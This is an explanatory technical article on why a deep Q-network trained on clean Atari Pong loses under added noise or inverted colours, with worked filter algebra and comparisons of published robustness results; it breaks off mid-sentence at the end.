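# Why a deep Q-network trained on clean Pong fails when the picture is noisy or its colours are inverted

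## How a deep Q-network sees and plays Pong

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the screen image and the score. It estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and a simple rule then picks the action with the highest estimate. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the method and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Until then, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), games researchers had mostly thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

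One of the seven games was Pong, a simple version of table tennis, and the DQN learned to win it while losing hardly a point. But the same network loses nearly every point when the picture's colours are inverted, and most points when random noise is added, even though the ball moves exactly as before. Different researchers have blamed the filters that process the pixels, the lack of variety in the training images, and the possibility that the agent never learned to follow the ball. Judging between these explanations requires an understanding of the game, the network, and what exactly changes when only the picture does.

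### The game and its score

The rules of Pong come from the manual of Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977), the cartridge that contained the game. Two paddles slide up and down at the sides of the screen, a player gets a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. The score appears at the top. In the one-player version, the computer moves the left paddle.

Researchers run Pong in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, where the agent controls the right paddle. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, part of the emulator's documentation, lists six actions. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that these amount to only three movements (stay, up, down), each with or without the fire button, which only starts play after a reset.

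A game's result is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Mnih and colleagues measured an average of −20.4 for an agent that presses buttons at random, which means it loses 21 points per game and wins about one point every two games. Their DQN averaged 20. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) reports nearly the same scores, −21 for random play and 20 for DQN. The human scores differ much more, with Mnih and colleagues reporting −3 for an expert after about two hours of practice and the later paper reporting 15, so "better than a human" is a loose standard in Pong.

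Random play is the more useful reference, and its score is close to the lowest possible. An agent that scores −20.9 on an altered screen has kept no measurable skill, but we can't tell from the score whether it came close to hitting the ball or stayed in a corner throughout.

### What the network learns

Write $s$ for what the agent currently observes, $a$ for an action and $Q(s,a)$ for the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Rewards further off count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step. Q-learning rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now must equal the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. A DQN with weights $\theta$ learns by reducing the squared violation of that condition:

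$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next observation, and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the training program keeps fixed for a while so that the target does not change with every update. In Pong, $r$ is 1 when the ball passes the opponent, −1 when it passes the agent, and 0 otherwise.

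Suppose the network's estimate for "up" is 0.50 in some position, neither player scores, and the best action in the next position has an estimated value of 0.60. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 0.594, and the update moves the estimate for "up" slightly towards it. Over many updates, the value of winning a point spreads back from the moment the ball passes the opponent to the paddle movement that sent it there.

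The program also stores past steps in a replay memory (the last million frames, in the 2013 version) and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. During training, the agent chooses all its actions at random at first and one in ten later on, so that it meets positions its current strategy would never reach.

The loss formula has no term for the ball or the paddles. The network can lower its loss by using any pattern of pixels that predicts points in the training images, and there is no penalty for relying on the exact grey of the background.

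### From the screen to the input

The emulator produces a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide, so a raw frame holds 100,800 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The standard preprocessing, which DeepMind settled on in the 2015 version of the DQN, reduces the frame in steps.

First the program combines each frame with the one before by keeping the larger value at every pixel. This restores objects that are missing from one of the two frames, since Atari games often draw an object only on every other frame. The program then converts colour to brightness, a weighted average of red, green and blue, and shrinks the result to 84×84 pixels. Finally it stacks the four most recent images into one 84×84×4 input, because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The stacked images are four frames apart, since the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it in between.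 The console draws 60 frames a second, so the stack spans about a fifth of a second of play.

The network receives no colour, so for a DQN "inverted colours" means inverted brightness. Inverting the colours before averaging them gives the same result as inverting afterwards. The order does matter for the step that keeps the larger of each pixel's values in two successive frames. On an inverted screen the ball is darker than its surroundings, so this step keeps the background wherever the ball has moved. Inverting at the start of the pipeline could therefore thin out a fast ball or erase it, which would make the game itself harder. Noise added at that point would also come out somewhat brighter on average and partly smoothed. It is therefore cleaner to define both alterations on the finished 84×84 greyscale image, with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

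### Through the layers

The input goes through three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each stop the network multiplies every pixel under the grid by its weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then passes positive totals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

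$$h=\max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Take a toy filter of 2×2 pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column and +1 in the right, and a bias of −0.3. Let the background have brightness 0.4 and the ball 0.9.

- Over plain background the products cancel to 0, the bias brings the total to −0.3, and the output is 0.
- With the ball under the right column the sum is −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0, the total 0.7, and the output 0.7.
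- With the ball under the left column the sum is −1.0, the total −1.3, and the output 0 again.

This filter detects the left edge of a bright object. It outputs zero at the right edge and wherever the contrast is too faint to overcome the bias, which acts as a threshold. Noise and inversion both disrupt this calculation, in different ways.

As a filter slides over the image, it produces a grid of outputs called its feature map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the layer sizes of the standard network. The map sizes and weight counts below follow from those layer sizes and Pong's six actions.

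| Layer | Filters or units | Size of each filter | Stride | Output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 | 8×8×4 | 4 | 20×20×32 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 64 | 4×4×32 | 2 | 9×9×64 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | 64 | 3×3×64 | 1 | 7×7×64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 | – | – | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 6 | – | – | 6 action values | 3,078 |

The stride is the number of pixels the filter shifts each time it moves. Each of the 32 filters in the first layer has 256 weights, 64 for each of the four stacked images, so a filter can in principle compare the ball's position at different moments. However, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, inspected agents trained with seven algorithms, including the DQN, and found that the learned filters commonly repeat much the same pattern across the four images, more faintly for the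 older ones.

Further up, each unit draws on a larger part of the screen: 8×8 pixels in the first layer, 36×36 by the third. The fully connected layer combines the whole 7×7 grid, and here a bright spot near the right edge and a paddle slightly below it can add up to a high value for "up". This layer also holds 95% of the network's weights. The first layer has less than half a percent, yet everything the later layers compute depends on its 32 feature maps. (The 2013 network was smaller, with 16 and 32 filters in two convolutional layers and 256 units after them, and it already played Pong about as well.)

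### The same game behind a different picture

A visual shift is a change in how the game looks to the agent while its rules, dynamics and rewards stay the same. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this using a base decision process $\mathcal{M}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},r,\mathcal{T})$, which consists of the game's states, the available actions, the rewards and the transitions between states, and an observation function $\phi$, which turns each state into what the agent receives. Clean Pong $(\mathcal{M},\phi)$ and altered Pong $(\mathcal{M},\phi')$ share the same $\mathcal{M}$ and differ only in the observation function.

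Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, allow the observation to be random as well, which noise requires, and they prove a useful equivalence. Let $\pi(a\mid o)$ be the agent's probability of taking action $a$ on receiving image $o$, and $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ the probability that the renderer with visual settings $\xi$ shows image $o$ in state $s$. Averaging over the images gives the agent's behaviour in terms of the true state:

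$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\int \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(do\mid s)$$

The agent's expected return in the altered game equals the return of $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game. Cherepanov and colleagues call the theorem purely representational, and it is close to bookkeeping, but it does settle where to look. A fall in score under a visual shift can only come from the agent choosing different actions in the same situations. The proof assumes an agent that reacts to its current observation alone. A DQN fits that description if one treats the four stacked images as a single observation and lets the state include the last few moments of play. (Fresh noise bends the assumption a little, since successive stacks share images and therefore noise.)

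A change in the game's rules can be much harder to spot on the screen than a change in its colours. The 1977 console had a difficulty switch that cut the player's paddle to half its length. This alters only a handful of pixels, but balls that the full-length paddle would have returned now go past, so even an agent with perfect eyesight has to play differently. Inverting the colours alters essentially every pixel but leaves the correct move in every position unchanged. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify such changes by the part of the interaction affected: the starting state, the observation, how the agent's chosen action is carried out, the game's dynamics or the reward. They warn that robustness to one of these is no evidence of robustness to another.

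Inverting the colours and adding noise both change the observation. Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, tested a trained DQN on each. Inversion replaces every pixel value $x$ with $1-x$, so a ball with pixel value 0.9 on a background of 0.4 becomes a ball of 0.1 on a background of 0.6. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

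Noise can be fresh or frozen. Fresh noise is a new random pattern on every frame, like static on an old television, while frozen noise is one fixed pattern laid over every frame. The "Noisy" Pong in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), an early and influential study of transfer between versions of the game, uses frozen noise. The study also includes flipped and zoomed versions. These meet the formal definition of a visual shift too, but unlike noise and colour inversion, they move objects to new places on the screen.

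Inverting the colours destroys no information. A single subtraction before the first layer would undo it, and the trained network would then play exactly as well as before. Frozen noise could in principle also be removed by subtracting its fixed pattern, except at pixels that the noise pushed past black or white. Fresh noise hides more, but at moderate strength a person can still follow the ball. The altered games therefore remain playable, and the failure comes from how the trained network processes the pictures.

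An agent trained on clean Pong can be tested on an altered version of the game in two ways. In a zero-shot test, the agent plays the altered game with its weights fixed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this setting as one that allows no further training in the test environment and no data from it. In fine-tuning, the network starts from its old weights and goes on learning in the altered game. A network that fails the zero-shot test completely can still relearn fast if the part that processes the picture is at fault but most of what it learned is still usable. It can also relearn slowly, perhaps no faster than a network that starts from random weights. Wibowo and colleagues therefore score the two separately, with one measure for the immediate damage and another for the later recovery.

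### How little the picture varies in training

Atari agents are rarely given a zero-shot test on altered frames. Kirk and colleagues observe that the standard Atari benchmark evaluates an agent on exactly the environment it trained in, whereas someone training an image classifier would always hold back some pictures for the test.

Very little of the picture in Pong changes during a game. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game as an 80×80 grid on which each paddle takes up 2×8 cells and the ball 1×2. Together they cover 34 of the 6,400 cells, or about half a percent of the picture, and the proportions are much the same on the DQN's 84×84 image. The rest of the picture is still, apart from the score, which changes at most 41 times in a game. Such and colleagues note that the console needs only 1,024 bits of memory for the complete state of a game. By comparison, one DQN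 input consists of 28,224 pixel values.

The motion varies less than one might expect. The Farama Foundation warns that Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can do very well by memorising a sequence of actions. Newer versions of the emulator counter this by randomly repeating the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This changes where the ball and paddles go, but not how they look. The background is the same grey in every frame, and the ball is always brighter than the background.

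Even a modest change to these constants affects learning. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (2015) reports that a DQN learned Pong faster when the background was black instead of the usual grey, and attributes this to the stronger contrast with the white ball. But that network trained on the black background from the start and could fit its filters to it, whereas a network trained only on clean frames has had no chance to learn that the grey could be different.

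## How far scores fall on altered frames

Hsu and colleagues trained a DQN on clean Pong for 10 million frames, then tested it without further training on ten games of each altered version. It averaged −15.9 with Gaussian noise and −20.9 with inverted colours, whereas a good DQN averages about 20 on clean frames.

If the opponent reached 21 in every game, an average score of −15.9 means that the agent won about five points per game, or roughly one rally in five. An average of −20.9 over ten games means that it won one point in total.

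### What the two scores can support

Random play is the natural comparison for the inverted game. Lu and colleagues use a random-play score of −20.7, slightly lower than the −20.4 in the original DQN paper. At −20.7, a random agent wins about three points in ten games, and if points come independently, it has about a 20% chance of winning one or none. At −20.4, it wins about six points, and that chance drops to about 2%. Ten games therefore can't show whether the agent on inverted frames plays worse than random or just as badly.

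On noisy frames, the agent still won about 51 points in ten games, far more than the three to six of random play, so it kept some skill. Ten games are too few to distinguish its average score of −15.9 from, say, −15. Hsu and colleagues also don't report how much scores vary between separately trained networks, so another DQN trained in the same way might lose by more or less.

The noise had a standard deviation of 15. This must refer to pixel values from 0 to 255, because noise that large on a scale from 0 to 1 would wipe out the picture. On the 0 to 1 scale, the standard deviation is about 0.06. A ball of brightness 0.9 differs from a background of 0.4 by more than eight standard deviations, so a person would see light grain but could still follow the game easily.

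The shorter version of the paper that Hsu and colleagues published in 2020 repeats both average scores but doesn't give the noise level or the number of games. The 2018 version also includes a retraining experiment with noise of σ = 50, more than three times as strong as the noise that produced the −15.9, and it would be easy to attribute that score to the stronger noise by mistake.

Neither version makes clear whether the noise was added before or after preprocessing. Shrinking the screen turns almost five raw pixels into one. If the noise was added before this step and the program averages those pixels, independent noise of σ = 15 comes out at about 7, and the network would have failed on a picture with about half the stated noise. The phrase "added to the inputs" suggests that the noise was added after preprocessing, but doesn't settle it. Hsu and colleagues also don't specify whether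 the noise was redrawn for each frame or kept fixed.

Inversion changes the frames more than the noise does, so the two scores don't establish that a DQN tolerates noise better than inversion. At the brightness values used above, inversion changes nearly every pixel by 0.2 and the ball by 0.8, while the noise typically changes a pixel by about 0.06. Stronger noise might well have lowered the agent's score to −20.9 too.

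### How much noise it takes

Two other tests on Atari Pong give context for σ = 15. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used random noise as a baseline for deliberately constructed attacks, with uniform noise between 0 and a maximum β on 42×42-pixel images. The agent played almost normally up to β = 0.02, but its performance fell severely from β = 0.05. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained DQNs on clean Pong and tested them with Gaussian noise, black and white specks, blur and pixelation, each at five strengths. Their agents failed on almost all the altered versions.

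The table puts the three tests on one scale, assuming that pixel values in the 2017 test run from 0 to 1. A uniform distribution of width β has a standard deviation of β/√12.

| Test | Noise | Standard deviation, pixels from 0 to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* | Uniform, β = 0.02 | 0.006 | Little effect |
| *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* | Uniform, β = 0.05 | 0.014 | Severe loss |
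| Hsu and colleagues | Gaussian, σ = 15 of 255 | 0.059 | −15.9 |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Gaussian, five levels | 0.08 to 0.38 | Failure on almost all altered versions |

In the 2017 test, a small increase in noise changed the effect from harmless to severe, at levels well below those Hsu and colleagues used. Uniform noise between 0 and β also brightens the picture by β/2 on average, so some of the damage may come from the change in brightness. I think the table shows that the score depends steeply on the noise level, but I would not treat the results as points on a single curve, because the agents and image sizes also differ.

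Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also tested whether a failing agent could detect that its frames had been altered. They trained several DQNs and treated disagreement between their value estimates as a sign of alteration. At σ = 0.18, this separated noisy frames from clean ones with a score of 0.65 at best, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At σ = 0.38, the score rose to 0.83. They ran these tests only on versions where the agent had failed, and their listed results for Gaussian noise begin at 0.18, so it is unclear how their agents performed at 0.08 and 0.12.

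Performance fell more gradually in a recent experiment, which used a home-made Pong rather than the Atari game. *CDRL* (2026) compares a network modelled on the cerebellum with an ordinary baseline, adding Gaussian noise to the agent's observations and disturbing some of its actions. With a 5% chance of disturbance per action, the baseline won 93% of the time without observation noise, 83% at noise level 1, 54% at level 2 and 33% at level 5. The cerebellar network did better throughout, but its win rate also fell, from 98% to 54%. These noise levels cannot be converted directly into Atari grey values.

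### Whether the learning method matters

A DQN is called a value-based agent because it chooses actions by their estimated value. A policy-based agent instead learns directly which action to take, usually as a probability for each. The two may respond differently to noise, because at many moments in Pong the ball is far away and all six actions are worth nearly the same, so a small error in the DQN's estimates can change which action it rates highest.

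Such and colleagues tested this on seven algorithms in 2018. Three were value-based (DQN and its successors Rainbow and Ape-X), two were policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), and two were evolutionary methods, which alter the network's weights at random and keep the changes that raise the score. All had the same convolutional layers. The researchers added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the preprocessed input and averaged the results over three training runs per algorithm and 13 games, which did not include Pong.

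They plotted the results in two ways. Let $S(\sigma)$ be an agent's score at noise level $\sigma$, $R$ the score of random play, and $S^*$ the best clean score that any of the seven algorithms reached on that game. Then the two measures are

$$\rho_{\text{own}}(\sigma)=\frac{S(\sigma)-R}{S(0)-R},\qquad \rho_{\text{best}}(\sigma)=\frac{S(\sigma)-R}{S^*-R}$$

By the measure $\rho_{\text{own}}$, the methods that learn a policy directly degraded less steeply. By $\rho_{\text{best}}$, the value-based methods had the better absolute performance.

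A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose random play scores 0, a value-based agent scores 1,000 on clean frames and 400 on noisy ones, and a policy-based agent scores 400 on clean frames and 280 on noisy ones. The policy-based agent keeps 70% of its clean score, while the value-based agent keeps only 40%. But if both noisy scores are divided by the best clean score of 1,000, the value-based agent is ahead, with 40% to the policy-based agent's 28%.

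The first measure also favours agents that make little use of the picture. An agent that repeats one fixed sequence of buttons loses nothing when the screen turns to static, and if that sequence beats random play, its $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is a perfect 1. The measure fails when an agent scores no better than random on clean frames, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Such and colleagues left three games out of that plot for this reason. They acknowledged that differences in clean performance confound the comparison, and proposed repeating it with agents of matched skill.

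By the same formula, if the DQN of Hsu and colleagues scored 20 on clean Pong frames, it kept about 12% of its margin over random play with noisy frames and none with inverted colours.

### Shifted and scaled frames

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*. They trained a DQN and a behaviour-cloning agent on the same recordings of Atari play. A behaviour-cloning network learns to predict which action the recorded player took, so it represents a policy directly and estimates no values. Neither agent saw altered frames in training. At test time the researchers shifted or rescaled the images by random amounts, then divided each agent's score on the altered images by its score on clean ones.

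The DQN held up better than behaviour cloning. Its ratio, summed over increasing strengths of alteration and averaged over six games, was 2.04 for shifts and 1.60 for scaling, compared with 1.26 and 0.87 for behaviour cloning. Because the ratio doesn't subtract the score of random play, it would normally make the weaker agent look more robust, since random play is a larger share of a low clean score. Behaviour cloning was generally the weaker agent but still had the lower ratios, so the DQN's advantage is probably real.

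This result counts against a simple rule that policies are more robust than value estimates. It is weaker evidence about noise and inversion, because shifting and scaling move objects but mostly preserve their brightness. Pong was again not among the games tested.

### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared four learning methods on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. They trained ten agents with each method, all using the same network architecture. Two of the methods, A2C and PPO, were policy-based. The other two were DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average.

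Every million training steps, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score over ten games:

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{altered}}-r_{\text{clean}}}{r_{\text{clean}}}$$

A $\Delta r$ of 0 means no change, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. During training, $\Delta r$ approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and none of the four methods scored measurably worse. The number of altered pixels therefore can't explain the drop in DQN's and QR-DQN's scores.

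Beylier and colleagues also estimated which objects each network relied on by tracing its output back through the layers and dividing it among the input pixels. Late in training, the bricks' share was about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN and about 20% in A2C and PPO. The methods thus failed when the researchers altered something the networks relied on heavily.

This study largely avoids the 2018 test's problem of unequal skill between agents. DQN scored only about 200 points on clean Breakout, but QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400, and QR-DQN's score still collapsed on altered frames.

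The replay memory from which both DQN and QR-DQN learn may be more to blame than value estimation. Beylier and colleagues retrained both with memories of 100 to 1,000,000 steps, using three agents per setting. Larger memories raised the weight on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQNs with smaller memories withstood the recolouring better, although their scores on clean frames were similar. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so memory size is not the whole explanation.

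How far this carries over to Pong is uncertain. The four methods relied on different objects in Pong too, but Beylier and colleagues recoloured only Breakout. New brick colours leave Breakout's ball and paddle unchanged, and an A2C agent can ignore the bricks. Inverting Pong changes the ball, both paddles and the background at once, so the agent can't avoid the change by ignoring the altered objects.

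Policy-based agents showed no general advantage in other recent tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that recolouring the player's boxer in the game Boxing cut the scores of DQN, PPO and IMPALA from above 90 points to just below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested DQN, PPO and C51, another value-based method, on altered Atari games, with three training runs and 30 games per environment. All three agents performed worse, by amounts that varied from game to game.

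*Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) found QR-DQN, another value-based method, less sensitive to noise than DQN in the Atari game Qbert, although the noise was present during training. On recoloured Breakout, where the colours changed only at test time, QR-DQN had no such advantage.

Outside Atari, Cherepanov and colleagues found that a PPO agent was brittle under purely visual changes, and that how much its performance fell depended strongly on the kind of change. Their agents mostly kept moving competently but failed to complete the task. Wibowo and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of learning methods depends on which part of the interaction between agent and environment changes, but none of the studies they mapped in detail had tested a change in the observation.

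## What noise and inversion do to a first-layer filter

A first-layer filter only computes a weighted sum of 256 pixel values and replaces negative totals with zero, so a few lines of algebra can predict how it responds to an altered frame. The results below come from that algebra rather than from experiments, and the counts in the examples are hypothetical.

Write $z=w\cdot x+b$ for the filter's response before the cut-off, so that its output is $\max(0,z)$.

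### Noise adds false responses

If each pixel value $x_i$ gains a random error $\varepsilon_i$, the response becomes $z+w\cdot\varepsilon$. With fresh noise, the 256 errors are independent, so their weighted sum is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on interpreting weather-forecasting networks, derives the same rule for convolutional layers in general.

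Frozen noise puts the same pattern $n$ on all four stacked images. Let $w_t$ be the filter's 64 weights for image $t$. The error is then $(\sum_t w_t)\cdot n$, because weights that fall on the same pixel in different images multiply the same number:

$$\text{fresh: }\ \sigma\lVert w\rVert\qquad\qquad\text{frozen: }\ \sigma\Big\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{4}w_t\Big\rVert$$

Frozen noise causes twice as much error as fresh noise in a filter that weights all four images equally. It causes no error in a filter that only compares images and whose weights cancel over time.

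Trained filters probably lie between these extremes, since Such and colleagues found similar patterns across the four images, but fading ones. If the weights halve with each step back in time, the frozen error is 1.6 times the fresh one. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, a trained Pong network effectively used one first-layer filter. Frozen noise adds up in that filter too, because its weights don't cancel over time.

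Suppose $\sigma=20/255\approx0.078$, a level Hsu and colleagues used when training with altered frames. Suppose also that the filter has $\lVert w\rVert=1$ and a response of −0.15 to the plain background, so it outputs zero there on clean frames.

- With fresh noise, the output is positive wherever the error exceeds 0.15, or 1.91 standard deviations. The chance of that is 2.8%, which gives about 11 false responses over the 400 positions of a feature map.
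- With frozen noise and equal weights in the four images, the standard deviation doubles to 0.157. The same threshold is now only 0.96 standard deviations away, the chance is 17%, and the map has about 68 false responses.

The ball activates far fewer positions. In JAXAtari, a re-implementation of the Atari games, the ball measures 2×4 raw pixels, or roughly 1×2 after shrinking. The filter is eight pixels wide and moves four at a time, so four filter positions cover any pixel away from the screen's edge. The ball can activate about four positions, or a few more if it straddles a boundary.

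The number of false responses depends steeply on the noise level:

| σ, pixels from 0 to 255 | False responses, fresh noise | False responses, frozen noise, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 15 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 11 | 68 |
| 50 | 89 | 140 |

Doubling the σ of fresh noise from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of false responses by about 400. A similarly steep rise could explain why the agent in the 2017 uniform-noise test went abruptly from normal play to severe loss, although that happened at lower noise levels. At σ = 15, the example gives 2 false responses with fresh noise but 40 with frozen noise.

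The counts somewhat overstate the harm from fresh noise, because most of the false responses it causes are weak. At σ = 20 they average 0.03, compared with 0.08 for frozen noise. False responses from fresh noise also appear and disappear, while those from frozen noise stay in the same places on the empty background, much as stationary objects would.

### Why the filter has so little margin

On clean frames, a filter's response to plain background is the same every time. The ReLU turns responses of −0.01 and −1 both into zero, so the training loss does not favour −1, even though noise is less likely to push it above zero. Training on noisy frames would penalise a response just below zero.

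How much better could a filter do? Let $p$ be the brightness that the ball adds to each pixel of the background. The ball raises the response by $w\cdot p$, and the ratio of this signal to the noise has an upper limit:

$$\frac{|w\cdot p|}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\le\frac{\lVert p\rVert}{\sigma}$$

In JAXAtari, the ball has a brightness of 236 after colour conversion and the background 87, a difference of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. After shrinking, $\lVert p\rVert$ is between about 0.47 and 0.68 in a single image, depending on how the ball lines up with the pixel grid. At σ = 20 the limit is therefore six to nine standard deviations, enough to tell the ball from the background with almost no errors.

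However, the filter reaches that limit only if its weights match the ball's exact position. The filter moves in steps of four pixels, so its weights must cover a larger area to detect the ball in many positions. Suppose it has a 4×4 block of weights of 1/4 on the latest image and zeros elsewhere, so $\lVert w\rVert=1$. A ball inside the block raises the response by about 0.245, only three standard deviations of the noise. If the background response is −0.15, the ball raises it to about 0.095, and noise hides the ball about 11% of the time. A lower bias would remove false responses but hide the ball more often. With the threshold halfway between the ball and background responses, the filter misses the ball about 6% of the time and responds falsely to the background at about the same rate.

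This does not limit the whole network, because other filters could do part of the job. But no choice of weights recovers the clean feature map from an image with fresh noise, which changes in every frame, because any filter with non-zero weights also passes on some of the noise. Frozen noise, which stays the same, is easier to remove in principle. A filter that responds only to differences between frames cancels it, but that filter also misses a paddle that is standing still. Subtracting the noise pattern would require a different bias at each position, but a convolutional filter has one bias for the whole map.

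The arrangement of a filter's weights matters as well as their size. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) compared two versions of the image classifier AlexNet, one of them trained to resist deliberately constructed attacks. That version had smoother first-layer filters, which blocked pixel noise of standard deviation 0.08, while the ordinary version's filters let it through. By the formula above, smoothing a filter of fixed norm doesn't reduce the noise in its output, but it strengthens the response to large, even shapes, so the filter needs less weight to detect them. This would help a filter detect a Pong paddle, which is about 2×6 pixels after shrinking. The ball is hardly bigger than a single grain of noise, so a smooth filter weakens both.

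### Inversion reverses the response

Replacing $x$ with $1-x$ gives

$$z'=w\cdot(1-x)+b=\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)+2b-z$$

The minus sign before $z$ means that anything that raised the response to the original picture lowers the response to the inverted one. The constant $\sum_i w_i+2b$ determines whether that response ends up above or below zero. The table shows the constant's effect in toy filters that are two rows high. The background is 0.4 and the ball, which fills one column of two pixels, is 0.9, and inversion changes these values to 0.6 and 0.1. The edge filter is the one from the earlier example. The table leaves out positions where the ball is only partly under the filter.

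| Toy filter, weights by column | Sum of weights | Bias | Output on clean frames | Output on inverted frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: −1, +1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 with the ball under the right column, otherwise 0 | 0.7 with the ball under the left column, otherwise 0 |
| Spot: −0.5, +1, −0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 with the ball in the middle, otherwise 0 | 0 everywhere |
| Brightness: +1, +1 | 4 | −2 | 0.6 on the ball, 0 on the background | 0 on the ball, 0.4 on the background |

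After the colours are inverted, the edge filter still detects the ball but places it one pixel to the side. The spot filter, which detects small bright objects, stops responding. The brightness filter responds everywhere except at the ball, so its feature map goes from nearly empty to nearly full. A trained network could contain all three kinds of filter, and its later layers would then receive a combination of feature maps that never occurred in training.

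*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), which tested image classifiers on inverted pictures, notes that inversion preserves edges and other structure and usually doesn't affect human perception. Inverting a Pong frame also preserves its edges, but an edge that ran from light to dark now runs from dark to light, and a ReLU filter responds differently to the two.

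### An exact correction for inversion

The effect of inversion on a first-layer filter can be undone exactly. Replace $w$ with $-w$, and $b$ with $b+\sum_i w_i$:

$$(-w)\cdot(1-x)+b+\sum_i w_i=w\cdot x+b=z$$

Every filter then gives the same output on an inverted frame as it gave on the clean one, and so do all later layers. In the toy brightness filter, the weights become −1 and the bias becomes 2. The inverted background then gives −2.4 + 2 = −0.4, as on clean frames, and the ball gives 0.6.

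*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model* (2016) proves a similar result for LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With the signs of its first-layer weights reversed, the network recognises digits with inverted greys as well as it recognised the originals. The biases don't need to change because that model first subtracts the input's average brightness.

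In the standard DQN, the correction changes 8,192 weights and 32 biases and leaves the other 1.68 million parameters unchanged. So a network that differs from the trained one only in its first layer can play inverted Pong perfectly. Training may still not find it easily. On the straight path from $w$ to $-w$, the weights pass through zero, where the filter's output doesn't depend on the picture. A filter that outputs zero everywhere in a set of frames receives no gradient, so training on those frames can't change it. Hsu and colleagues did find that a pretrained agent learned inverted Pong far more slowly than one that started from scratch.

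### Where the alteration enters the pipeline

The formulas so far assume finished 84×84 frames. Altering the raw screen instead changes the results considerably.

Shrinking the picture by averaging raw pixels reduces independent noise from σ = 20 to about σ = 9. In the worked example, this reduces the number of false responses from 11 to less than 0.01 with fresh noise, and from 68 to about 7 with frozen noise.

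Software differs in how it averages pixels when resizing the screen. Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, two widely used reinforcement-learning libraries, average over the full area. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes bilinear interpolation, which in its plain form mixes only the four nearest raw pixels and would leave σ at about 13. EnvPool, another library, lets users choose the resizing method. Two experiments that add the same noise to the raw screen can therefore give their agents quite different pictures.

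Preprocessing keeps the larger of two successive values at each pixel, so fresh noise on raw frames also brightens the picture on average. The larger of two independent errors averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ above zero, or about 11 grey levels for σ = 20, which shifts the filter's response by about $0.044\sum_i w_i$. For the 4×4 block filter, whose weights sum to 4, the shift is 0.18. That is enough to raise a background response of −0.15 above zero, so the filter would respond almost everywhere even after shrinking had removed most of the grain. Frozen noise doesn't cause this shift, because both frames carry the same error.

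The same step causes the trouble with inversion. Inverting two successive values $a$ and $c$ of a pixel before taking the maximum gives

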